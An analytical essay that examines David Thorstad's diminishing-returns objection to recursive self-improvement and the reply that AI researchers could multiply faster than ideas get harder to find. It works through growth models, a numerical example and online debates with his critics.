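# David Thorstad's "ideas get harder to find" objection to recursive self-improvement, and the reply that AI multiplies researchers

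## Thorstad's argument that AI research will meet diminishing returns

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems then carry out the next round. Many writers on AI have expected this process to speed up once it begins, because each generation of systems would be better at research than the last. The philosopher David Thorstad, of Vanderbilt University, thinks they have too little reason to expect this. He thinks that in AI research, as in other research, the easy discoveries come first and later ones take more effort. His critics reply that AI could multiply research effort faster than discoveries get harder to make, and much of the dispute is about whether it would.

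### The singularity hypothesis

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1966 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom defended versions of the idea at length, Chalmers in a 2010 article and Bostrom in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

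Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, restates the singularity hypothesis as a claim with three parts. The first part identifies the quantity that grows as the general intelligence of self-improving AI systems. The second is that this growth accelerates. The third is that it continues until it produces a discontinuity in human history, after which humanity's fate depends on artificial agents orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than people. This last part sets a very high bar. Chalmers considers a machine at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. Thorstad disputes the claims about growth, but he grants two things that many other sceptics contest, that "general intelligence" is a coherent notion and that AI may come close to the human level.

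How demanding the hypothesis is depends on the kind of growth it requires. Growth is usually measured in relative terms, so a rise from 1 to 2 counts the same as a rise from 2 to 4. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, and it can be rather slow by the standards of an intelligence explosion. Thorstad calculates that at 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would still take twenty years.

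Growth is strictly accelerating only if the percentage rate keeps rising, so steady exponential growth does not qualify. The usual model is hyperbolic growth, which approaches infinity at a finite date. In the simplest case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months. Thorstad also counts sustained exponential growth, which Chalmers uses, as a version of the hypothesis, but he notes that most authors have something faster in mind.

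Thorstad uses world population to show that a period of very fast growth, even a real one, is weak evidence that the growth will be sustained through many further orders of magnitude. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 fitted the trend with a hyperbola that wrongly predicted an infinite population in 2026.

### Five reasons for doubt

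Thorstad gives five reasons for scepticism, including diminishing returns, which he does not treat as decisive. He also argues that growth this fast and prolonged is improbable at the outset, so its defenders need strong evidence for it, beyond showing that it is physically possible. A third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of the processes in an algorithm can speed up and the rest cannot, the whole can become at most ten times faster, and mines, chip factories and power supplies are also hard to speed up all at once. A fourth is physical limits, since the transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom and the energy they need threatens to overheat the circuit. Finally, intelligence seems to rise more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear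 gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and Thorstad doubts that anyone would say this made computers 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad says that these reasons do not make a singularity physically impossible. They do mean that its advocates need to argue for it, and he finds the arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom too weak. He has also moderated his language over time. In the abstract that the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, posted with the working paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible". In the published version he calls them "undersupported". In the body of the working paper, Thorstad (2022) recommended "very low credence" in the hypothesis, and he dropped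 the "very" in the journal article. An assumption can lack support without being implausible, so the later wording commits him to less. He is still not neutral, since the journal article keeps his remark that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", though he now adds that others may disagree.

### Good ideas become harder to find

Thorstad introduces the argument from diminishing returns with an analogy to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch because they live in the shallows and take any bait. The remaining fish are shrewder and live deeper, so the wait for a catch grows from minutes to hours, then to days or weeks. Thorstad writes that many social scientists think nearly all research follows this pattern beyond a certain point.

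In such cases, research productivity falls. Research productivity is the amount of progress that a unit of research input yields, and research input is the amount of research effort, whoever supplies it. Thorstad mistakenly defines research productivity the other way around, as "the amount of research input needed to produce a fixed output", which rises as ideas get harder to find. The slip doesn't affect his argument, since his examples and conclusions all fit the standard sense. He claims that research productivity eventually falls, though he allows, in the published version only, that it may hold steady or even rise at first.

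He supports the claim with three cases. In the 1950s the US Food and Drug Administration approved over forty drugs for every billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending, but by the 2000s it approved fewer than one. In farming, research spending in developed countries rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields per acre dropped by 15%. Thorstad takes the farming figures from a review by Alston and colleagues. At face value, they imply that a dollar of farm research bought roughly half as much yield growth at the end of the period as at the start.

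The drug figures are the most dramatic and the hardest to interpret. Thorstad takes them from a 2012 paper by J. W. Scannell and colleagues. In a later essay for the OECD, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell traces much of the decline to the industry's past success. When a patent expires, the drug becomes cheap and works as well as ever, so any new drug in the same field has to beat it. Scannell writes that investment in such fields earns little "even if the ideas themselves have not become harder to find". Firms move instead to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which laboratory models don't reliably predict what will work in patients. Researchers have also given up some productive methods for good reason, including the freedom doctors had in the 1950s to experiment on the sick. The decline stopped around 2010, when approvals per dollar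 began to rise modestly, partly because companies turned to rare diseases.

Scannell lists the exhaustion of opportunities as one of two main explanations for the decline in drug research productivity, and thinks it helped push researchers towards less productive methods. But the drug record doesn't support Thorstad's stronger conclusion that good ideas simply became harder to find.

Computer chips are a clearer example, and one closer to AI. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity, so dividing a technology's rate of improvement by that number gives the productivity. Chips kept improving at about the same pace, but doubling their density came to require more than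 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell about eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, halving roughly every ten years. Bloom and colleagues report the same pattern of rising effort and falling productivity across the industries, products and firms they examined.

Thorstad uses the chip record to answer the suggestion that AI might be an exception to diminishing returns. He argues that an industry cannot keep multiplying its research effort like this forever, and he cites forecasters who expected Moore's law to end within the decade or thought it had already ended. But chips are the hardware AI runs on, and none of his three cases measures research on algorithms or training methods. For that part of AI research, his argument rests on analogy.

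### Would AI researchers escape the rule?

Thorstad finds "a sliver of truth" in the objection that ideas get harder to find only for human researchers. Research productivity falls partly because researchers have to maintain a large stock of knowledge as a field matures, and AI systems handle large stocks of knowledge very well. But he argues that the main cause is "a feature of problems, not agents". Any sensible researcher, human or artificial, will make a disproportionate share of the easy discoveries early on and face harder ones later. Thorstad adds that Tom Davidson and David Roodman, whose models he counts among the arguments for the singularity hypothesis, include falling research productivity in those models.

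The other defence is that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement. If, to take an invented figure, each cycle left research 5% less productive than the one before, then after fifty cycles a unit of effort would yield about a thirteenth of what it yielded at the start. Thorstad therefore allows that diminishing returns may be no severe threat to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He applies the argument to the many orders of magnitude of improvement that the singularity hypothesis requires.

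Thorstad uses this argument against Chalmers, who holds that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a matching gain in skill at designing intelligent systems. If research productivity falls, the gain in design skill will eventually be smaller than the gain in intelligence. As evidence, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. He says the difference in their ability was small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, when easy ideas were still plentiful. Rapid returns at that point don't show what returns will be after many rounds of improvement.

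Bostrom gives a more detailed argument. He calculates the speed at which intelligence grows by dividing "optimization power", the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving AI, by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is only exponential. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supports this by claiming that capacity historically doubled every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that effort was far from constant, because doubling hardware capacity came to require eighteen times as much of it. He infers that recalcitrance has been rising.

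The objection to Bostrom's history is sound, but the chip figure alone doesn't show that recalcitrance has risen. The eighteen-fold rise is in effort per doubling, whereas Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit, and a doubling in 2014 added far more transistors than one in 1971. With a doubling every two years, the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than a hundred thousand. Recalcitrance in this sense has risen only if intelligence grows far more slowly than transistor counts, which is the last of Thorstad's five reasons.

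### Yield and effort

Thorstad's claim is about how much a given amount of research effort yields, not how much effort there will be. In a footnote that does not appear in the 2022 working paper, he writes that diminishing research productivity is "not a claim about the research inputs supplied by artificial ..." but about the rate at which fixed inputs produce increases in machine intelligence. One can therefore accept it and also believe that AI systems will be more intelligent than human researchers, remember more, learn faster and specialise less. Harris, in *Summary*, a short account of the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, writes that AI may well speed up research compared with human scientists and engineers, but is still likely to meet diminishing returns once the easiest discoveries are gone.

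Counted this way, an AI system that does the work of ten researchers adds ten researchers' worth of input but does not make ideas easier to find. Merely listing the advantages of artificial researchers therefore does not refute Thorstad's claim that research productivity will fall. But that claim alone does not establish how fast progress will be, because progress depends on both input and productivity.

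Research productivity in the chip industry fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, but chip density kept doubling every two years because research effort rose enough to compensate. At 2014 productivity, ten times the 1971 effort would have doubled density more slowly than that, and thirty times the effort would have doubled it faster.

Thorstad has good reason to think that human effort cannot keep rising at such a rate, since companies run short of people and money. In recursive self-improvement, however, the improved systems also do the research, so progress can add to research input. In his discussion of diminishing returns, Thorstad does not estimate how fast this input would grow or how fast productivity would fall in research on AI software, so he does not establish which would be faster.

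## The reply that AI multiplies researchers faster than ideas get harder

In the second of three posts about his paper on his blog, *Reflective Altruism*, Thorstad makes a stronger claim than he does in the paper. He writes that if each doubling of intelligence is harder to bring about than the last, "the pace of doubling will steadily slow", even if AI systems eventually do all the research. A commenter on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum quoted this sentence beneath Nicholas Kruus's summary of the paper and called it wrong, but added that the paper avoids the mistake. In the paper, Thorstad says only that falling research productivity would exert "substantial downward pressure on the rate of intelligence growth", which leaves open the possibility that something else pushes growth up more strongly.

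The commenter's researcher-scaling reply is that AI research effort could do that. If better AI lowers the price of work equivalent to a researcher's year, the same budget buys more research, which can lower the price again. If the price falls fast enough, research effort grows hyperbolically, even though each doubling of intelligence takes more effort than the last.

The commenter agrees with Thorstad that nobody has defined "intelligence" precisely enough to support a tight argument, and so prefers to count research labour. This leads to a weaker conclusion, since the commenter concedes that the argument doesn't show that AI will become orders of magnitude smarter than people. But the commenter thinks it would matter about as much in practice if AI did orders of magnitude more intellectual labour than humans.

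Jaime Sevilla of the research organisation Epoch AI made a similar reply in May 2024, beneath the summary by Harris, which was all Sevilla had read of Thorstad's argument. Sevilla cited *Explosive growth from AI automation*, by Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), as showing that hyperbolic growth can arise even when innovation meets strong diminishing returns. Two conditions come with this claim. AI has to be able to substitute for people in most economically useful tasks, and it must be possible to turn economic output into more AI workers. (Thorstad answered that his paper never treats diminishing returns as decisive and isn't about the economy.)

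Harris was not convinced that Erdil and Besiroglu's paper counts against Thorstad. The paper is about whether AI could speed up economic growth by a factor of ten or more, which could happen without any AI being able to overpower humanity. Harris also noted that the paper gives reasons to doubt such a speedup, including regulation, reluctance to deploy AI that might be misaligned, and the fact that computers and electricity did not speed up growth by much. Still, the blog sentence is about whether growth slows, and the economists' models are relevant to that.

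### The model

Sevilla had in mind the semi-endogenous growth model, in which progress depends on research input and each further percentage gain needs more input than the last. In 1995, Charles Jones introduced the assumption that ideas get harder to find. Sevilla credited the model to Paul Romer, but in Romer's 1990 model a constant number of researchers could sustain a constant growth rate.

The same model can describe AI research. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of computing hardware can do with current algorithms. Then:

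growth rate of A = c × (research input)^lambda × A^(−beta)

Here c is a constant that sets the overall speed. Lambda measures how well simultaneous research input adds up. If lambda is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.68 times as fast, because some duplicate each other's work. Beta measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If beta is 0.5, each time A doubles, the same researchers achieve only about 0.71 times as much percentage growth as before.

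With a fixed human workforce and beta above zero, the growth rate of A keeps falling. If the workforce grows by a constant percentage each year, A settles into steady exponential growth, at a rate equal to the workforce's growth rate multiplied by lambda/beta, a ratio called the returns to research, or r. The chip industry's history roughly fits this second pattern.

When AI systems do the research, the size of the workforce depends on A. Suppose the hardware is fixed. A rise in A then lets the same machines do more research, and effective research input rises as A to the power gamma. If gamma is one, doubling A doubles research input. Putting this into the equation, and absorbing any constants into c, gives:

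growth rate of A = c × A^(gamma × lambda − beta)

So a 1% rise in A raises the growth rate by about gamma × lambda per cent through the extra research, and lowers it by about beta per cent because the remaining ideas are harder. Growth accelerates if gamma × lambda is greater than beta, is exponential if they are equal, and slows if beta is greater. When gamma is one, the condition for acceleration is that r is above one.

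Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has used models of this kind. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* weighs the feedback from AI doing research against diminishing returns. A second paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulates this feedback loop with hardware held constant and AI research labour proportional to the level of software, which amounts to setting gamma to one.

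### A worked example

The figures below are invented to show how the equation behaves. In every case lambda is 0.75 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months. The last column gives the time for ten doublings, which multiply A by about a thousand.

| Researchers | Beta | Gamma | First three doublings (months) | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human workforce | 0.5 | n/a | 12, 17, 24 | 75 years |
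| AI | 0.5 | 1 | 12, 10.1, 8.5 | 5.2 years |
| AI | 1 | 1 | 12, 14.3, 17 | 25 years |
| AI | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12, 13.1, 14.3 | 15 years |

Ideas get harder to find in all four cases, but progress accelerates in only one of them. In that case, doubling A doubles research input, which would make progress 1.68 times as fast if ideas were no harder to find. But the same effort now yields only 0.71 times as much as before, so progress is 1.19 times as fast (1.68 × 0.71), and the next doubling takes 10.1 months instead of 12. Research productivity has fallen, since twice the input produces only 1.19 times the speed, but the extra input makes up for it.

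Each doubling in this case takes about 84% as long as the one before, and the infinite series adds up to about 75 months, so growth is hyperbolic. The blog sentence is therefore wrong as a general rule, though it is right about the other two cases in which AI does the research. Whether the pace slows depends on the values of gamma, lambda and beta, and "each doubling is harder than the last" means only that beta is above zero.

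Sevilla also complained that Thorstad conflates a fast takeoff with a slow one that is still hyperbolic. If the first doubling in the example took twenty years instead of twelve months, the same exponents would mean that growth became infinite after about 126 years. Growth would accelerate the whole time, but for decades it would be too slow to call an explosion. AI research can also be fast without accelerating. With beta at 1, AI researchers take 25 years to complete ten doublings that would take a fixed human workforce about a thousand years.

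It wouldn't be wise to read the 75 months as a date on which anything becomes infinite.

In the equation, the exponents never change, A can rise without limit, and improvement is continuous, whereas real AI systems arrive in generations. Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth towards infinity at a finite date is harder to get than economic models of this kind imply, partly because of the time each generation takes. If every generation took at least a month to build and was at most twice as efficient as the last, A could at most double every month, which would be extremely fast but only exponential growth.

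### When output can buy more AI workers

The example holds hardware fixed, so the only way to get more AI researchers is to write better software. Sevilla's second condition drops this restriction, which makes acceleration much easier.

Suppose that economic output is proportional to the number of AI workers multiplied by the level of technology, and that a fixed share of output goes into making more AI workers. The AI workforce then grows exponentially even if technology doesn't improve. If technology doubles, the workforce's percentage growth rate doubles too. An exponentially growing workforce can keep technology improving however large beta is, and each improvement makes the workforce grow faster. A larger beta only delays this acceleration.

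This is why Sevilla can accept strong diminishing returns and still predict hyperbolic growth. The result depends on no important input staying scarce. But even if land and other fixed inputs accounted for a tenth of output, r would only have to exceed 0.1 in the standard version of the model, compared with 1 in the software-only version.

But this loop depends on the physical economy. People or robots have to build the chip factories and power stations, which Thorstad expects to become bottlenecks. The software loop could run much faster, but it has to meet the stricter condition. Sevilla adds that growth could reach ten times the rate of today's richest economies even if AI took no part in innovation or couldn't do every task, though a jump to a higher rate is not the same as accelerating growth.

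### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance has the same structure. *Superintelligence 6*, an online guide to the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, describes a "crossover" after which much of the optimization power comes from the AI. In the worked example, the crossover is the move from a fixed human workforce to AI researchers.

The two formulas look different because Bostrom counts units of intelligence gained, while the growth model counts percentages. Multiplying the growth rate by A converts one into the other:

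increase in A per unit of time = c × A^(gamma × lambda) ÷ A^(beta − 1)

The numerator of this fraction corresponds to optimization power and the denominator to recalcitrance. If beta is one, recalcitrance is constant. If beta is between zero and one, recalcitrance falls as A rises, just as the effort per added transistor fell. This is true even though each doubling of A takes more effort than the last.

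In the growth model's terms, Bostrom's assumptions for hyperbolic growth set gamma × lambda to one and beta to zero, so ideas don't get harder to find at all. These assumptions are stronger than necessary, because when gamma × lambda equals one, any beta below one produces hyperbolic growth.

The chip record suggests that beta is well below one for chips. Research effort per doubling rose eighteen-fold over roughly 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the one before. If lambda is one, beta is about 0.2. The figure Thorstad uses against Bostrom therefore shows that ideas got harder to find, but not that they got harder fast enough to stop acceleration if researchers had multiplied along with the chips.

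A better answer available to Thorstad is that transistor counts and software efficiency are not the same as intelligence. Suppose intelligence rose by one unit each time A doubled, in line with the linear gains that Thompson and colleagues found in chess and weather prediction. Going from one unit to a thousand would then take 999 doublings and multiply A by more than 10^300, which no physical process could deliver. A could still accelerate for a while, and that could matter a great deal, but it would not produce the thousandfold gain in intelligence that the singularity hypothesis calls for.

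### Do copies count as more researchers?

Much of the reply depends on gamma. Halving it in the worked example turned acceleration into a slowdown. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought set gamma to one by default in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), which defends a weak and a strong version of the singularity hypothesis. When Kirk-Giannini presented the paper on the EA Forum, a critic objected to that default.

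The critic first argued that results don't improve in proportion to computing power. Doubling the time ChatGPT spends thinking, or the time OpenAI spends training it, doesn't make its answers twice as good. In OpenAI's own results, each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying computing power again. If research input behaved like this, gamma would shrink towards zero as A grew, and progress would eventually slow for any beta above zero.

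Kirk-Giannini replied that the comparison is not apt, because duplicating an AI researcher lets a lab work on several tasks in parallel instead of trying to improve accuracy on one. This seems right but incomplete. Accuracy also can't rise above 100%, so it is a poor measure of how much research gets done. The critic conceded that accuracy is an imperfect proxy but thought it better than counting completed tasks, since quality matters more than quantity in research. Asking five copies of ChatGPT for project ideas will not make the ideas five times as good.

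The critic's other argument was that AI copies are identical, whereas every new human researcher brings different ideas, training and background. Kirk-Giannini answered with a thought experiment in which a top lab can either copy Ava, one of its talented engineers, or hire the same number of other engineers. The copies would start with no new ideas, but they could retrain and think of new things. If the lab hired instead, it would draw from a limited pool of talent, so its later recruits would on average be worse than Ava. Kirk-Giannini granted that gamma need not be exactly one, but was confident that it is close to one for a digital researcher as flexible as a human.

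The critic accepted that a couple of extra Avas would raise output roughly in proportion, but said a large company staffed entirely by Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory" with all of Ava's blind spots. In the critic's view, science depends on collaboration and fierce disagreement between different people. The critic also suspected Kirk-Giannini of imagining a future AI as a little person inside the computer, when it may have quite different strengths and weaknesses from a human researcher.

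Both of them may be right about Ava, because a few copies and a few million copies are different cases. Kirk-Giannini's comparison with hiring is most persuasive for small numbers, but the reply needs gamma to stay high through many doublings. The groupthink objection, though, applies to copies of one system, and in recursive self-improvement later researchers are not copies of earlier ones. Part of each rise in A may consist of better researchers, who could notice what their predecessors missed.

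Lowering gamma for overlap among AI copies also risks double-counting, because lambda already accounts for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If lambda's value comes from human research teams, only overlap beyond what is normal among people should lower gamma. The critic also doubted that AI researchers would share the beta of human ones, but Thorstad's own view supports the reply here. If the growing difficulty of research is "a feature of problems, not agents", there is some reason to apply the human beta to AI researchers.

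Progress can accelerate even if gamma is below one. With lambda at 0.75 and beta at 0.5, gamma has to be above two-thirds, so each doubling of A must add at least 59% to effective research input. A workforce of Avas could waste much of its effort and still accelerate progress. With beta at 0.7, though, gamma would have to exceed 0.93, and even modest groupthink would make progress slow down. Neither the Ava thought experiment nor the ChatGPT comparison measures gamma precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

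## Thorstad's answers to his critics

Thorstad has answered his critics in comments on the EA Forum and in a podcast interview. Most of his answers concern what the singularity hypothesis claims and who has to prove it. He spends little time on the growth model.

### One reason among five

On 22 May 2024, in a comment below Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper, Thorstad told Sevilla that diminishing returns are not a decisive obstacle: "of course they aren't: just strengthen your growth assumptions proportionally". He counts them as one of five reasons to doubt the hypothesis, and he thinks its defenders still need to give a strong argument to overcome all five.

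So the two agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether anyone has given good reason to believe the stronger assumptions. In the growth model, the stronger assumption is that gamma × lambda is larger than beta. In the paper, Thorstad asks for more than "a few suggestive considerations".

A model in which progress accelerates under some parameter values does not meet this standard by itself, because it shows only that acceleration is possible, which Thorstad never denied. But it also makes the burden of proof look lighter, since it would hardly be extraordinary for r to be 1.2 rather than 0.8. Predicting only that progress will accelerate for a while therefore requires ordinary evidence about a few numbers. It is harder to show that those numbers would stay favourable while intelligence rose by several orders of magnitude.

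A commenter called RobertM asked what evidence could show that, "short of us stumbling into the situation under discussion". RobertM also argued, without relying on growth models, that humans are probably close to the least intelligent beings that could design something smarter than themselves, and that AI already far surpasses them at chess, Go and other tasks for which engineers have found the right training. This is a reason to think that intelligence far above the human level is possible, but a much weaker reason to expect AI to improve at an accelerating rate, which is what Thorstad doubts.

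Thorstad did not reply to RobertM in the thread, but his paper contains part of an answer. In it, he invites defenders to propose a measure of intelligence that has risen exponentially, and writes that nobody has yet produced a plausible one. He also objects that Chalmers's Turing example samples growth at only "a single point on a curve".

Toby Ord, of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, takes up both issues in his August 2026 paper on intelligence explosions. On measurement, he points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the usual rating system, but that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Measured this way, the programs have improved exponentially. This weakens Thorstad's fifth reason, that exponentially more computing power appears to bring linear gains,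 at least where it rests on chess and Go. It doesn't prove Thorstad's critics right, because nobody has shown that odds of winning measure intelligence better than Elo does.

Ord also shows that no measurement over a limited range can settle whether growth will keep accelerating, because returns may change beyond that range. He still counts high returns over some range as evidence, and he would also look at whether returns are rising or falling and how short each cycle of improvement can become. Ord's answer to RobertM is better than the one in Thorstad's paper. Nothing observed beforehand could prove that growth will continue through several orders of magnitude, but if Thorstad accepts partial evidence, he should give some weight to measurements of current returns.

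Thorstad relies on five reasons together, so a critic who answers one still has to answer the other four. Another commenter, calebp, responded to the argument from bottlenecks that the inputs to AI research can partly replace each other. A lab that runs short of data can design algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. That makes some bottlenecks less severe, though it is hard to see what would replace a chip factory that takes years to build.

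Thorstad plans to use the same cumulative approach in a book, *Beyond Longtermism*, to argue against longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go well should be a leading moral priority. He described the plan in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an October 2025 interview with Jacob Haimes, host of the Into AI Safety podcast. He distrusts objections that claim to find one fatal flaw, and prefers many overlapping objections that each assume little. A single reply is unlikely to defeat such a case, but the case is also harder to assess, because Thorstad doesn't say how much more confident he would be in the singularity hypothesis if one of the five reasons failed.

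### The economic singularity

On 24 May Sevilla brought up the economists' models again. Thorstad replied that his paper is "about the technological singularity, not the economic singularity", which would be runaway growth in economic output. He said economists generally regard an economic singularity as a fringe idea, though many take it seriously enough to discuss. He advised Sevilla's institute to publish in leading economics journals if it wanted to change economists' minds, and otherwise to defer to them.

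Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, did not see the distinction. He replied that the economist William Nordhaus had used "economic singularity" in the same sense as "technological singularity", and that economists generally think innovation is the main cause of long-term growth. Thorstad's paper supports half of this, since he writes there that, on leading theories of growth, rapid technological progress from AI would lead to runaway economic growth. But an economic singularity need not bring a technological one. As Harris objected, the economy could grow explosively without any AI being able to overpower humanity.

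Harris suspected that some people in the thread were thinking of AI that can do most economically useful work, and others of AI that can defeat all human resistance. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a hypothesis in between, that the economy would grow more than tenfold within a decade. This requires growth of about 26% a year, compared with roughly 3% for the world economy today. Cotton-Barratt thought people could remain safely in control during such growth, and wanted to keep the name "singularity" for it. Thorstad's concerns about bottlenecks count against this hypothesis, but his doubts about machines a thousand times more intelligent than people don't.

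Thorstad could have relied more on the economists' scepticism. If a technological singularity would bring about an economic one, then reasons to doubt the economic one are also reasons to doubt the technological one. But Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that most economists reject the premise of human-level AI. He wanted to know how likely explosive growth would be if AI matched human intelligence, ran five times as fast, and could control robot bodies that cost $20,000 each. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach the human level, so economists who doubt explosive growth only because they doubt human-level AI give him no support.

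Greenblatt offered no survey to support the guess. He also expected economists to contribute little of use, a belief that makes it easier to dismiss their disagreement. Some economists have since studied the question, including Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek, who wrote a 2026 working paper with Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden on when automating AI research produces explosive growth.

### Has growth accelerated before?

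Sevilla had also written that accelerating growth was the norm for most of human history, and that growth of 10% a year has happened, as in China in the 2000s. Thorstad replied, correctly, that steady 10% growth is exponential, and that a jump to a higher rate is different from a rate that keeps rising.

Thorstad's claim about history is more doubtful. He called it "deeply misleading" to say that acceleration had been the norm, because the fastest sustained growth anyone has seen is exponential. In his view, humanity has moved from slower to faster modes of growth, but growth has not accelerated within any mode. Greenblatt answered that this contradicts the historical estimates as he understands them, and that moving from slower to faster growth sounds very much like acceleration. He also doubted that history divides neatly into modes, since the likely drivers are population growth and a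 gradually improving ability to develop technology.

Well-known research supports Greenblatt's side. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer studied a million years of population estimates and found, as Ord recounts, that the population growth rate was roughly proportional to population size, which makes the curve hyperbolic. The usual explanation is that more people have more ideas, and those ideas let them feed more people. David Roodman's 2020 analysis of world output over about twelve thousand years also points to a hyperbolic trend.

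The commenter who objected to Thorstad's blog sentence used Roodman's work to challenge his starting point. The commenter argued that if hyperbolic growth is one of the most robust patterns in world history, it is not extraordinary to suppose that it will roughly continue. The commenter conceded that this doesn't imply a singularity in intelligence, but thought that a large rise in intelligence would be unsurprising in an economy growing that fast. Thorstad cites Roodman's model in the paper but does not discuss the historical pattern.

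The main dispute is whether the data show one continuous acceleration or a few separate speed-ups, such as those that came with farming and industry. Figures for the distant past are rough reconstructions with long gaps between them, so they can fit either account. In both accounts, the percentage growth rate rose over the whole period, which is enough to support Sevilla's remark if it is about millennia.

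But the acceleration stopped. World population growth peaked in the 1960s, and the world economy has grown more slowly in recent decades than it did then. Anyone who expects growth to accelerate again therefore has to explain why it would.

According to the researcher-scaling reply, Kremer's feedback loop depends on prosperity producing more people, and it weakened when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI could restore the loop if economic output can buy more AI workers. The historical record makes this mechanism more credible, but the mechanism operated over centuries, and the record doesn't show how quickly ideas get harder to find in AI software.

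### How long acceleration has to last

Another critic, commenting on Kruus's summary, asked Thorstad why growth had to be "sustained". The critic found no support for the word in Thorstad's opening definition of the singularity hypothesis, and thought a few days of an intelligence explosion might be enough. Thorstad answered that growth must be sustained to produce the discontinuity in human history that the hypothesis predicts. If acceleration ends early, he argued, the result may be as impressive as the rise in world population, but it is nothing like crossing the event horizon of a black hole. One or two sudden leaps to superintelligence would avoid the need for sustained growth, but Thorstad thinks such leaps are harder to defend, and that anyone who relies on them has given up the appeal to recursive self-improvement.

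The critic replied that the discontinuity comes when humans are no longer the smartest agents or in control of their own fate. The critic thought humanity would certainly have crossed the event horizon if intelligence passed the human level and then grew exponentially for another 200 years.

Thorstad and his critic disagreed partly because the critic measured the explosion in days and Thorstad measured it in orders of magnitude. Hyperbolic growth can cover more orders of magnitude in its last few days than in all the months before them, so a short explosion could still be sustained in Thorstad's sense. They still disagree about how far above people AI has to be. Thorstad follows Chalmers's comparison with the mouse, and Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set the minimum at two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. The critic requires much less, but treats being the smartest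 agent as the same thing as being in control. The critic still needs an argument to connect the two, since the most intelligent people alive don't control everybody else.

Ord examines whether acceleration can last that long. A lab has to design, train and test a system before that system can help build its successor, and Ord calls the time one such cycle takes the generation time. It can be seconds for a change to the software around a model, months for a better way of training one from scratch, and decades for a new method of making chips.

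Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the gains have no upper limit and the generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. He illustrates this with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on chips whose speed they keep doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so the speed reaches infinity after four years. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, growth never reaches infinity, however large each gain is. Ord thinks a minimum is very likely.

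That counts against hyperbolic growth, but growth can accelerate without being hyperbolic. Ord gives the example of an AI that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the monthly gain kept rising by ten percentage points, the AI would be about 310 times as capable after a year and would pass a thousand times its starting level in the fourteenth month. Its capability would never reach infinity, but Thorstad's hypothesis requires only acceleration through several orders of magnitude.

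Ord finds a less extreme course of events plausible. In it, growth is exponential while humans do the research, and accelerates as AI takes over more of the work and shortens the cycle. Once the cycle can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as the AI approaches some limit. This resembles Thorstad's picture of history, in which growth moves from a slower mode to a faster one.

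Even so, growth in the faster mode could be very rapid. Suppose that AI capability doubles every year with a six-month cycle, and that automation cuts the cycle to one week while each cycle brings the same percentage gain as before. Capability would then double every two weeks and rise a thousandfold in about twenty weeks. Thorstad counts sustained exponential growth as a version of the singularity hypothesis, so a minimum generation time is not enough to defeat the hypothesis in this case. He would have to argue that the gain per cycle will fall, which again raises the question of whether AI research effort can grow faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

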